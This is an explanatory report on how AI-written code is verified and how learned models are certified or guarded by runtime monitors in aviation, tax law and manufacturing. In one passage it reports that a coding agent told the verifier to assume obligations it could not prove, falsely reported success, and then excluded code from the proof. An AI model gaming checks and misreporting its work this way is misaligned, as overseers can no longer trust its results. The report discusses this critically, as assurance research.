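The same team shows that a success rate can mislead. They rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on 164 small programming problems, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the result had to be, and only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. For most of the programs, Dafny had checked only that they were well formed and would finish. A buyer who is told that software is "verified" should ask to see the specification.

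### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 adds

Recent work in mathematics has mostly answered the objection that machine-checked proofs are too laborious for anything large. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September 2026, producing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. In November, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported that 1,000 agents had proved it again in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long. Anthropic had given these agents a head start of 60 statements to aim for and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof.

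The largest example is Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), which covers the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, formalized it in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. They also found 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, which experts had relied on for decades.

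A reader can trust the result without reading all 43 million lines, provided they trust the kernel and check that the final statement, with its definitions, is the intended theorem. This check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means. Anthropic also had a program compare the statement with the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. No such library exists for housing benefit rules or the behaviour of a flight control system, so these results are strong evidence about the proof step but almost none about the specification.

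### Tax and benefit law as code

Han and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on law. They had language models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs in Lean, with one small function for each computed box. The system ran each program on sample returns from a free tax package, compared the results with the expected ones, and had the model rewrite the code where they differed. The final test used returns that accountants had written and the models had not seen. The table gives the share of 2025 returns that were right in every box the researchers checked.

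| Model | Model fills in the return itself, with web search | Program written in one pass | Program after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

The percentages in the first column are consistent with a total of 50 returns and those in the other columns with a total of 40, so the columns may not be exactly comparable. A repaired program still has a large advantage, and its errors, like those of any fixed rule, are easier to find and correct.

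A score of 100% is weaker than a proof. The test returns covered only 73% of the branches (the "if this, then that" paths) in the programs. The team therefore took 50 boxes at random and had an AI try to prove that the code from Claude Opus 5.5 always agreed with a reference version. It succeeded for 43. Of the other seven, six contained errors by Opus, and one revealed an error in the reference, which gave certain widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specified $200,000.

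Tax forms are also an easy case, because officials have already interpreted the statute and broken it into steps. Benefit rules are often messier. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o on food assistance and Medicaid rules from seven US states. According to Digital Government Hub's page on the report, the models produced better code when the prompts were detailed and the policy was simple, and the researchers wanted people to review every output. These models are much weaker than those in the tax study, so the results are a poor guide to how well AI can handle benefit law now.

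Several projects translate law into Catala, a programming language that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed for the purpose. Statutes typically give a general rule in one article and exceptions in others, perhaps many pages away. Programmers using an ordinary language have to merge these into one long chain of conditions, but Catala lets them keep each exception beside the legal text it comes from and selects the one that applies. If two exceptions of equal rank apply at once, the program reports a conflict. A programmer and a lawyer usually sit together and annotate the law line by line, as *Machina Pauliana* (2026) describes.

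A language model can draft the program. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the output was syntactically valid. Valid syntax means only that a computer can read the code, which is much easier to achieve than translating the law correctly.

### One clause, two programs

A Korean rule shows how a translation can settle a legal question without anyone noticing. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) in Korea get advantages in tax, finance and public procurement. A firm that outgrows the limits normally keeps its status for a three-year grace period. When the government changed the limits in 2015, a transitional clause let firms that had been SMEs under the old rules remain SMEs until 31 March 2018, and excluded them from the grace period. A programmer, or a model, might write:

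```
if firm was an SME under the old rules:
    if date is 31 March 2018 or earlier:  SME
    else if firm is within new limits:    SME
    else:                                 not an SME
```

The last line assumes that the exclusion from the grace period continues after March 2018. The clause can also be read as excluding these firms only during the transition, so that a firm still above the limits in April 2018 could then begin its three years of grace. Replacing "not an SME" with "SME for three more years" gives a second, equally tidy program. Each program would pass a proof against a specification based on its own reading, and Catala would report no conflict in either.

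Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, compared the two readings with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports. In the 189 cases where the readings gave different answers, the companies' statements fitted the stricter reading, which was Bae's own, 130 times and the generous one 59 times. This is evidence of how companies understood the clause, but it is not a ruling on what the clause means, and Bae does not treat the question as settled.

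People also make such choices without stating them. Bae cites a study in which coders with legal training encoded the Australian Copyright Act differently unless they had first agreed on key terms. One remedy is to have several models translate the same provision into code and use a solver to find cases where the programs disagree, as researchers have done with EU law. A lawyer then has to decide only those cases. But this method misses errors that all the models share, and Tan cites research on more than 350 language models showing that their errors overlap substantially.

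### Why a checked tool needs less scrutiny

Aviation already has a rule for how far to trust a tool that helps make software. If developers use a tool to skip, shorten or automate a required step and nobody verifies its output, they must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its job. The standard DO-330 describes how to do this at five tool qualification levels (TQL), with TQL-1 the strictest. The level depends on the software's design assurance level and on what harm the tool could do.

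| Software level | Tool could put an error into the software | Tool could miss an error, and its result replaces other checks too | Tool could miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If nobody checks a code generator's output, a single fault in the generator can put an error into the aircraft. A fault in a checker causes harm only if the code also contains an error that the checker misses, so the standard's requirements for checkers are much less strict. At TQL-1, a developer would have to document and test the generator about as rigorously as flight software, which is hardly possible for a language model. But if people and qualified tools carry out every required check on the code, the model needs no qualification, just as a human programmer needs none. The verifier must be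 qualified instead, but it is a much smaller program whose developers specified its behaviour.

This reasoning assumes that the two faults coincide only by chance, and AI agents weaken that assumption. An agent that keeps rewriting its code until the verifier accepts it is also searching for gaps in the verifier. Early in Philipp's project, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it inserted instructions telling the verifier to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof. Ye and colleagues had to reject 14% of their best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating. Their grader copies only the permitted parts of the agent's work into a clean project and rejects unapproved assumptions, and a developer of flight software would need a similar check.

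"Every required check" also includes much human work, such as the reviews DO-178C requires of the links between code and requirements. Philipp found that the agents' code could be reviewed, but some of it duplicated logic and some comments did not match the code.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof shows that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. A proof of the Robodebt program would have confirmed that it averaged people's incomes as the department had specified.

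In the furnace example, someone might specify only that the highest reading must not be negative. Vempaty and colleagues show that a program can satisfy a specification like this while returning 0 as the highest of 5, 3 and 7. A furnace relying on that program would never shut down. Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose proof does not refer to a specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another failed tests the system had not been given. Weak specifications are the most likely explanation for most of these failures, although faulty tests or translations could have caused some.

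Philipp's software had similar defects. In a program for secure remote logins, the agent swapped two items in the formula for the encryption keys. The verifier proved every obligation and the connection opened normally, but the first encrypted message failed when the other side was running OpenSSH, an independent program. Nobody had specified the order of the items, so the verifier could not check it. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, promises in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* that its new AI code generator "proves every line", but the login program also passed all its proofs and still had this defect.

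Supporters can fairly reply that software written by people has the same weakness, and that certifiers have always had to review requirements. AI makes the problem worse only if one model writes the specification, the code and the tests, because all three can then contain the same misreading and still agree with each other. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code writes the specifications as well as the programs and proofs, so the workflow relies heavily on testing and human review.

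They also say that a specification is shorter than a program and easier to review. This is true of Fermat's theorem and the furnace, but much less so of tax law, where the formula for a box on the form is almost the program itself. Proving that a tax program meets its specification therefore adds little unless someone other than the program's author wrote the specification.

The more convincing reply is that engineers can test specifications directly. They can check whether a specification rejects wrong answers, which would expose the flaw in the furnace specification. They can have an AI try to prove that no program could satisfy it, a method that helped Ye and colleagues find several errors that manual review had missed. They can also check it against official test data, independent programs and records of past decisions to find misreadings that its author might not notice. None of these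 methods proves that a specification is right, and a person still has to approve it, but that is much less work than reviewing all the code, and they can do it before the program affects anyone.

The approach doesn't work for the runway camera, because nobody can write a formal specification of "this image contains a runway" for a verifier to check a program against.

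## The case for certifying a trained model once it is frozen

Nobody can write down the rule for recognising a runway, but a network can learn the task from photographs. Many aviation regulators and manufacturers think such a network can be approved much like other aircraft equipment. The developer finishes the training, freezes the weights, and gives the authority evidence about the data, the training, the network's performance and the computer that will run it. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the committee writing the main standard for this, treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified.

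The argument depends on freezing the model so that the network on the aircraft is the same one the developer tested. EASA therefore does not currently accept models that keep learning in service. But the rules for aircraft software are based on the assumption that a person wrote its behaviour, and freezing the model does not solve that problem.

### Why learned weights do not fit DO-178C

Suppose an aircraft must warn its crew if it is below 1,000 feet with the landing gear up. Under DO-178C, the developer of critical software links this requirement to a more detailed one that names the signals and the threshold, then to the code and the tests. The code may be a single "if" statement.

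The developer must also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. At design assurance level (DAL) C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, so the gear warning must sound in one test and stay silent in another. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough for the gear warning: low with the gear up, high with the gear up, and low with the gear down.

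The code that runs a neural network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats this for each layer. A reviewer can trace that code to a requirement to "run the network", but the same code could recognise runways or cats, depending on the weights, of which there may be millions. DO-178C allows a program to read data files, but requires the developer to show that the values in them are correct. Nobody can say what value a particular weight should have, because a second training run could produce quite different weights that work equally well. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either, since almost any image runs all the code.

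These problems mostly start at level C. At level D, DO-178C does not call for the detailed requirements or for measuring code coverage. The developer mainly has to show that the software meets the top-level requirements, and a network can pass that kind of test. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing standards to establish what a new one would have to add. It concluded, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own.

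### The W-shaped process

EASA's substitute, learning assurance, consists of planned steps that give adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and handles new inputs. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, running down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean added a second V for the data and training to make a W.

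For a runway camera, the developer would begin with the operational design domain (ODD), a list of conditions with a permitted range for each, such as distance from the runway, approach angle, time of day and visibility. It also covers camera properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. One range can depend on another, so the system might have to work from five kilometres away in clear air but only from two in haze. The domain can also be narrower than the conditions in which the aircraft flies. If the network performs badly in snow, the developer can exclude snow, and the crew must then land some other way. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats the domain as a key part of the developer's argument because it determines where the network must work and what data the developer must collect.

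The developer must also know where each photograph came from, how it has since been altered, how accurate the labels are, and whether the collection covers the domain. The developer divides the photographs into a training set, from which the network learns, a validation set, used to choose between versions of the network, and a test set, kept aside for the final examination. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no examples with the other two and ideally to consist of real data, with synthetic images only where necessary. A test set that shares no images with the others can still overstate the network's performance. For example, two frames filmed a tenth of a second apart are different images, but they are so similar that a network trained on one is being tested on little that is new when it is given the other.

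Before training, the developer writes down the network's architecture, the learning algorithm, the method for choosing the starting weights and the performance the network must reach. After training, the developer has to show that the process is reproducible and stable, for example by changing some of the training data or the random starting weights and checking that the resulting network performs about as well. If the network then fails on the test set and the developer goes back to improve it, the test set may no longer be valid, because repeatedly adjusting a network until it passes fits it to the test. Retesting may then require new test data, such as photographs.

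The developer also tests the network on images from outside the domain, images altered to fool the network, and difficult images within the domain, such as those with fog or sensor noise.

### What the mathematics guarantees about new images

EASA also wants a number for how much worse the network could perform in service than it did in development. Statistical learning theory offers formulas for this. In one that EASA gives as an example, the gap *G* between the two error rates satisfies

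*G* < √[(*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *n*]

with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. Here *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns a family of networks is able to fit. A more flexible family has a higher *d* and so a weaker guarantee, because it can memorise its examples instead of learning anything general from them.

Suppose *d* is 10,000, which would be low for a network that processes images, and the developer has a million photographs. With *δ* at 1%, the formula gives a gap of up to 23 percentage points. The guarantee therefore allows a network that was wrong on 1% of its training images to be wrong on up to 24% of new ones. To reduce the maximum gap to one point, the developer would need about 1.2 billion photographs.

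EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. As an alternative, it points to a bound calculated from a large separate test set, which does not depend on the model's complexity. With 99% confidence, the error rate measured on 100,000 independent test images would be within about half a percentage point of the true rate. This is far more useful, but still far from the failure rates that aviation requires for its most critical functions.

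Both calculations assume the images in service come from the same mix of conditions as those in the data. If the developer photographed mostly dry runways and the aircraft flies to wet ones, neither guarantee applies.

### Keeping the network the same on the aircraft

Developers train neural networks on large computers with graphics processors, but aircraft carry much smaller computers. Most of the evidence comes from the large computer, so it applies to the network on the aircraft only if that network produces the same outputs as the trained one. Engineers call this property semantics preservation.

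A trained network changes several times before it runs on an aircraft. First, the developer removes the parts needed only for training, turns the weights into constants and converts the file to a format that the aircraft's tools can read. The developer may then simplify the arithmetic to save time and memory. Finally, programmers write the software that runs the network, or generate it with a tool, and this software must meet DO-178C like any other airborne software. A mistake at any stage could produce a network that appears to work but behaves differently from the trained one. For example, a programmer might supply colours in the order blue, green, red to a network trained on red, green, blue.

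To show that the meaning has survived, the developer first records an exact description of the trained network and decides how far the outputs may differ. Allowing no difference requires the aircraft's computer to perform the same operations in the same order with the same number format. Otherwise the developer sets a tolerance, as the makers of the two helicopter networks did for weight and load. The developer then runs the test set on the aircraft's computer, compares the results with the earlier ones and explains any differences. EASA also wants an analysis of how the two machines differ, for example in their mathematical libraries, and expects developers to need special methods, possibly including formal proof, to show that the network has kept its required properties.

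If an optimisation changes the network's behaviour, as it did in the 12-bit version of the helicopter networks, the changed network has to go through the learning verification again.

A small tolerance is easier to justify for a quantity than for a yes-or-no answer. An error of 0.0000007 in an estimate of a helicopter's weight is harmless. But if the runway network reports a runway whenever its score reaches 0.5, a score of 0.5000002 on the training computer could become 0.4999999 on the aircraft, and the runway would disappear from the display. Such cases should be rare, and a score so close to the threshold is not a reliable guide anyway. The developer still has to look for them separately, because the average difference will not reveal them.

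EASA waives the comparison of the two platforms if the developer verifies all the network's properties on the aircraft's own computer. That is sensible for small networks, but running millions of images through a larger one on a slow processor may take too long. Graphics processors on board would be faster, but EASA says they need new guidance, because their internal scheduling can be non-deterministic and their parts can interfere with each other in very complex ways.

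### Formal verification with two neurons

Formal verification can cover every input in a stated range, while testing covers only the images someone has chosen. A tiny network is enough to show how formal verification does this.

Suppose a network receives one number, *x*, which says how far the aircraft is to the left (down to −1) or right (up to 1) of the runway's centre line. It has two neurons and outputs the size of a steering correction, *y*:

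*h*₁ = max(0, *x*)

*h*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

The engineers want to prove that the correction never exceeds 1. A quick method looks at each neuron separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak, because it ignores that the two neurons cannot both reach 1 for the same *x*.

The exact method splits the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first neuron outputs 0 and *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. There are no other cases, so the property holds for all infinitely many values of *x* in the range.

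If training had produced *h*₂ = max(0, −1.2*x*) instead, the second case would fail. The verifier would return a counterexample such as *x* = −1, where the correction is 1.2, and the engineers would know what to fix.

Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so 300 neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to go through one by one. Reluplex, a program that Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published in 2017, left the neurons undecided at first and solved the remaining linear equations and inequalities. It split a neuron into its on and off cases only when it could not make progress otherwise, and so avoided most of the splitting.

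Reluplex was tested on 45 neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. For 42 of the networks, Reluplex proved that, within a stated range, the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. It also found a case in which one network violated a different desired property. Some proofs took more than a day, and some attempts ran out of time.

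These results were important because no amount of testing could have established them. But they prove only particular properties, and a network could satisfy all of those properties and still give poor advice in encounters they do not cover.

### What newer verification tools can handle

Researchers have compared verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. The tool α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2024. It calculates upper and lower limits for many neurons at once on graphics processors, and splits the problem into cases only where those limits are too loose. This makes it far faster than Reluplex. In 2022 the competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights.

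This increase in size somewhat overstates the tools' progress, because the question for an image classifier is much narrower. Typically, the tool takes a single photograph that the network classifies correctly and checks whether the answer stays the same if some or all of the pixels become slightly lighter or darker, a property called local robustness. A proof for one photograph of a runway does not cover a photograph of another runway, or even of the same one after rain. In 2024, EASA regarded formal methods as promising but limited to local evaluations of this kind. The collision-avoidance networks allow broader proofs because each input has a physical meaning. An engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers, but cannot describe a runway as a range of pixel values.

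Rounding can also undermine a proof. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but the aircraft's computer rounds numbers. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology constructed images on which networks failed even though a verifier had certified the networks as robust on those images. To rule out such failures, a developer has to prove the property with a margin larger than the possible rounding error, or use a verifier that models the computer's arithmetic.

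### Approvals in aviation so far

The most concrete progress is the agreement between Collins Aerospace and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. Collins used a compact neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company chose this function, which is classed as DAL D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so an error would do little harm. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its data, its training and its test results. The FAA then agreed on how such evidence could show compliance in an issue paper, a document that settles questions existing rules do not answer.

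That agreement concerns the method of approval, at the level where DO-178C causes networks the least trouble. At level C there are demonstrations but less official experience. In 2023, Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues presented a system that reads airport signs and was designed to satisfy level C. They used two different networks side by side, an established way in aircraft design to reach a higher level with components developed to a lower one. This works only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes, and networks trained on similar photographs may well fail on the same sign.

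In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, under special conditions that EASA agrees with each applicant. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) mentions no such approval and describes assistance to aircrew as something that the industry is already exploring. General rules are also still on their way:

| Document | Scope | Latest status |
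|---|---|---|
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | General requirements for machine learning that assists people or works with them | Published November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; responses still pending in September |
| EASA's second proposal | Application of those requirements to each field of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| EASA's concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published June 2026; comments closed in August |
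| ED-324, also called ARP6983 | Supervised learning without adaptation in service, up to DAL C | Still a draft; target date 31 December 2026 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) gives the dates for the first proposal and the September status of both. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gives the planned year for the second, and EASA (2026) gives the dates for the concept paper. The second proposal will probably involve more work than the first, because EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules to amend, on subjects from aircraft design to ground handling.

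ED-324 has also taken longer than planned. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE gives the new target date and expects the accompanying examples in June 2027. The first edition leaves out information security and human factors, and there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B.

Publishing the standard may not settle the matter, because the two main regulators want somewhat different things from it. EASA wants it in time to support its own rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on how developers should work and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the intended domain,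 and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them.

The FAA has a good point. For ordinary software, a disciplined process counts as evidence partly because each step produces something a reviewer can read, and nobody can read a trained network that way. But a regulator that examined only the finished model would still need to know where the test data came from, so it cannot ignore the process entirely.

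### Machines and medicines

Factories have a similar approach under different names. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety, sorts AI technology into three classes by how well existing methods work for it. The report also grades how the AI is used. The most demanding grade is for AI that is part of the safety function and can make its decisions automatically, as in a camera that stops a robot arm. Lower grades cover AI that only diagnoses faults in the safety system, AI that engineers use while developing it, and AI outside the safety function that could still affect it indirectly. The lowest grade is for AI that designers have separated so well that it cannot affect safety.

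A manufacturer can therefore make approval easier by choosing a better-understood model or by giving the model less to decide. The same person-detecting network is much easier to approve if it only slows the arm early to avoid unnecessary emergency stops, while a light curtain remains responsible for safety.

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements that a manufacturer could be certified against. ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440 to fill that gap, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. The draft of the next IEC 61508 relies on it for class II technology.

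Draft European rules for making medicines allowed only frozen models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Commission published the draft in July 2025 as Annex 22 to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft called frozen models static and required them to be deterministic as well. It said that in critical applications manufacturers should not use models that keep learning, models whose output can vary, or generative AI, including language models. They could use generative AI elsewhere if qualified staff took responsibility for checking its output.

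Inspecting glass vials for cracks with a camera would be a typical permitted use. Under the draft, the manufacturer must describe the intended use and the expected variation in the vials, and set acceptance criteria at least as strict as the performance of the process the model replaces. If human inspectors find 98% of cracked vials, a model that finds 96% is not good enough. The test vials must be independent of those used for training, and the manufacturer must restrict access to them so that developers cannot tune the model to the test. The model should also record a confidence score for each result, and the manufacturer should consider having it return "undecided" when the score is low.

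This is an easier setting than an aircraft. The line can set aside a vial with an unclear result for a person to examine, and the factory can hold back a whole batch for days if something looks wrong. The factory also controls the lighting, the camera and the glass, whereas aviation has to apply the same method to a scene that nobody controls.

### Can anyone show that the data are complete?

The approach depends on the operational design domain and the data. If they leave out something that matters, the network can fail even if every later step succeeds.

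Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations. Suppose the runway domain has ten conditions, each divided into five ranges. That makes 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations. EASA expects developers to evaluate the network's performance with coverage of all pairs of conditions. There are 45 pairs of conditions with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 in total. A single photograph covers 45 of these, so a modest collection can cover them all. But that collection may still lack any photograph that combines a wet surface, low sun and worn markings, and so miss a failure that occurs only when all three are present.

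More data can reduce that problem, but it helps less with a condition that nobody listed. For example, airports mark a closed runway with large crosses. If the developer did not think of closed runways, the training set and the test set may both lack them. A statistical test that compares the two sets will then show a close match, because they share the same gap. EASA describes several methods for checking whether data are representative, and they are good at finding imbalances in conditions that someone has defined, such as too few photographs taken at dusk. EASA concedes that it is impossible to codify every possible background in an image. It suggests methods that judge whole images, including functions that estimate whether a data set belongs to the intended domain, but such a function may have been trained on incomplete data.

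Defenders of certification can answer that nobody has proved a list of requirements complete for ordinary software either. Experts review the list, accidents and incidents reveal omissions, and the industry corrects them. EASA likewise has experts review the domain. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands proof, but the two cases are not quite equal. Someone reading the code can work out in advance what a program will do if its programmer forgot closed runways, but nobody knows what a network trained without them will do until it is given one.

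The answer is much stronger for small domains. The altitude adviser replaced an existing algorithm, so its developers could in principle generate the right answer for any input. EASA therefore allows test sets made entirely from a high-fidelity model in such cases. The runway camera is the hardest of the three cases, and the vial camera falls between the other two. Regulators' decision to stop at DAL C for now therefore seems well founded, although a fixed ceiling is crude because a network with six numerical inputs and a known right answer may deserve more trust than DAL C allows, and a camera network may deserve less.

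### Could a language model pass?

None of these rules yet covers language models. EASA's 2024 guidance left them out, and according to Avionics and Testing Innovations, the agency will extend its framework to generative AI later. A developer can freeze a language model's weights as easily as those of any other network, so freezing is not the obstacle to certifying one.

The operational design domain of a language model is harder to define. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different inputs of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but no short list of conditions separates the questions a model must answer well from the rest. The data requirements are also hard to meet. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens from the web and other sources, and a company that buys access to a model usually cannot find out what data was used or who checked it. EASA lets applicants reuse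 a model that someone else has trained, but they must have adequate technical documentation and show that the model's original domain and purpose fit the new ones.

Formal verification of large language models is even further off. The largest have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16. Even with faster tools, a proof would still require a suitable property, such as an output staying within a range of numbers, and "the answer is true and relevant" is not that kind of property.

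A frozen model is easier to assess when its task is narrow. An airline might use a language model only to sort maintenance reports into 20 categories. It could describe the reports it receives, have mechanics label a few thousand, freeze the model and measure how often it chooses the right category. The accuracy of that measurement depends on the number and selection of the reports, not on the size of the model. An authority that judged the finished model, as the FAA prefers, might accept such evidence for a use with little effect on safety. An authority that required evidence about the full learning process would still ask about the original training data, and the airline could probably satisfy it more easily with a small classifier trained on its own reports.

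## The case for surrounding the model with fixed checks

Certifying a trained model means showing in advance how it will behave. Supporters of runtime assurance think engineers can often avoid this by adding a much simpler component that can override the actions the model proposes. Engineers specify and test this component in the ordinary way, and it is the only part that has to be deterministic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes such checks as a practical complement to testing and proof, particularly where nobody can yet verify the complete learned system.

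Fixed checks have already saved pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce the method. The system's response did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, so it could have done the same for a neural network at the controls.

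### How the monitor knows when to take over

Imagine a learned controller driving a car towards a wall. The backup controller can do only one thing, which is to brake as hard as possible. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs a distance of

*v*² / (2*a*)

to stop. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. A car that is 24 metres from the wall at this speed has not hit anything yet, but the brakes can no longer prevent the crash. Engineers call the states from which the backup controller can still keep the system safe the recoverable set. Here it contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves enough room to brake.

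A monitor repeats the same steps, say ten times a second:

1. It reads the car's speed and its distance from the wall.
2. It calculates where the car will be one cycle later if the model's command goes through.
3. If the car will still be in the recoverable set, the switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch hands control to the backup controller, which brakes.

At 20 metres per second, the car covers two metres in each cycle. If the model commands the car to hold that speed 28 metres from the wall, the monitor allows it, because the 26 metres left after that cycle will still be enough to stop in. At 26.5 metres, the monitor applies the brakes, and the car stops 1.5 metres short of the wall.

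If the car starts in the recoverable set, it can never hit the wall, whatever the model commands. The proof does not refer to the model, so it still holds when the model changes. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee depends on the monitor and the backup controller running in every cycle. A model that took up all the time on a shared processor could prevent both from running without giving a single dangerous command.

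The recoverable set of an aircraft is usually too complicated to express as a formula. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position and check that it stays within the limits. Unlike a factory robot, an aircraft cannot simply stop to reach a safe state, so the manoeuvre has to end in something the aircraft can keep doing until fuel runs low, such as circling at constant altitude.

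### The Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. Its inventors wanted to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and replace control software while the equipment was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Its use with learned controllers came later. Engineers still have to design the switching rule separately for each application, which limits how much work one project can save the next.

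*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) allows even the backup controller to be unverified, because the monitor checks each of its plans before the system relies on it. If a new plan fails the check, the system uses the last one that passed. In simulations, this kept groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks from colliding, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

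ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) sets requirements for using the architecture, mainly in uncrewed aircraft.

| Part | What it does | Must meet the required assurance level? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Flies the aircraft normally; can be a learned model or a person | No |
| Input manager | Checks the sensor data | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects dangerous behaviour and chooses the response | Yes |
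| Switch | Connects exactly one controller to the aircraft | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Yes |

The designer sets a trigger threshold inside the real limit. For example, a drone that must stay below 120 metres might be climbing at five metres per second. If the monitor and switch need half a second to react, the drone rises another 2.5 metres. If it then takes five metres to stop climbing, the threshold can be no higher than 112.5 metres, and a careful designer would lower it further. The recovery function handles threshold crossings as part of normal operation, and the safety system has failed if the drone passes 120 metres.

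The designer must also work out where the protection applies. If the monitor works everywhere but the recovery function can land the drone only within two kilometres of its base, the drone is protected only within that range, and the standard forbids relying on the system beyond it.

In return, a manufacturer can use a component with no aviation paperwork, such as one from the car industry, and can change it after approval with little repeated work. The standard also tells designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. One reason is that a monitor that has to intervene constantly is a nuisance. During Auto GCAS development, a pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also measured when pilots would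 pull up, and made the program wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a recovery that would clear the ground.

### A learned planner in a robot cell

A light curtain keeps people and robots apart, so a manufacturer needs a different arrangement for a robot arm that uses a learned planner to pick parts from a bin beside a worker. The planner chooses the arm's path and proposes a speed. A safety-rated laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and a safety controller of the kind factories already use compares that distance with the distance the arm needs to stop.

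The designer calculates this distance as for a light curtain, then adds how far the arm could move towards the person before it stops. The person again walks at 1.6 metres per second. The controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then slows by 3.33 metres per second every second. The allowance is 0.95 metres, of which 0.85 is for a person reaching forward and 0.1 for measurement errors.

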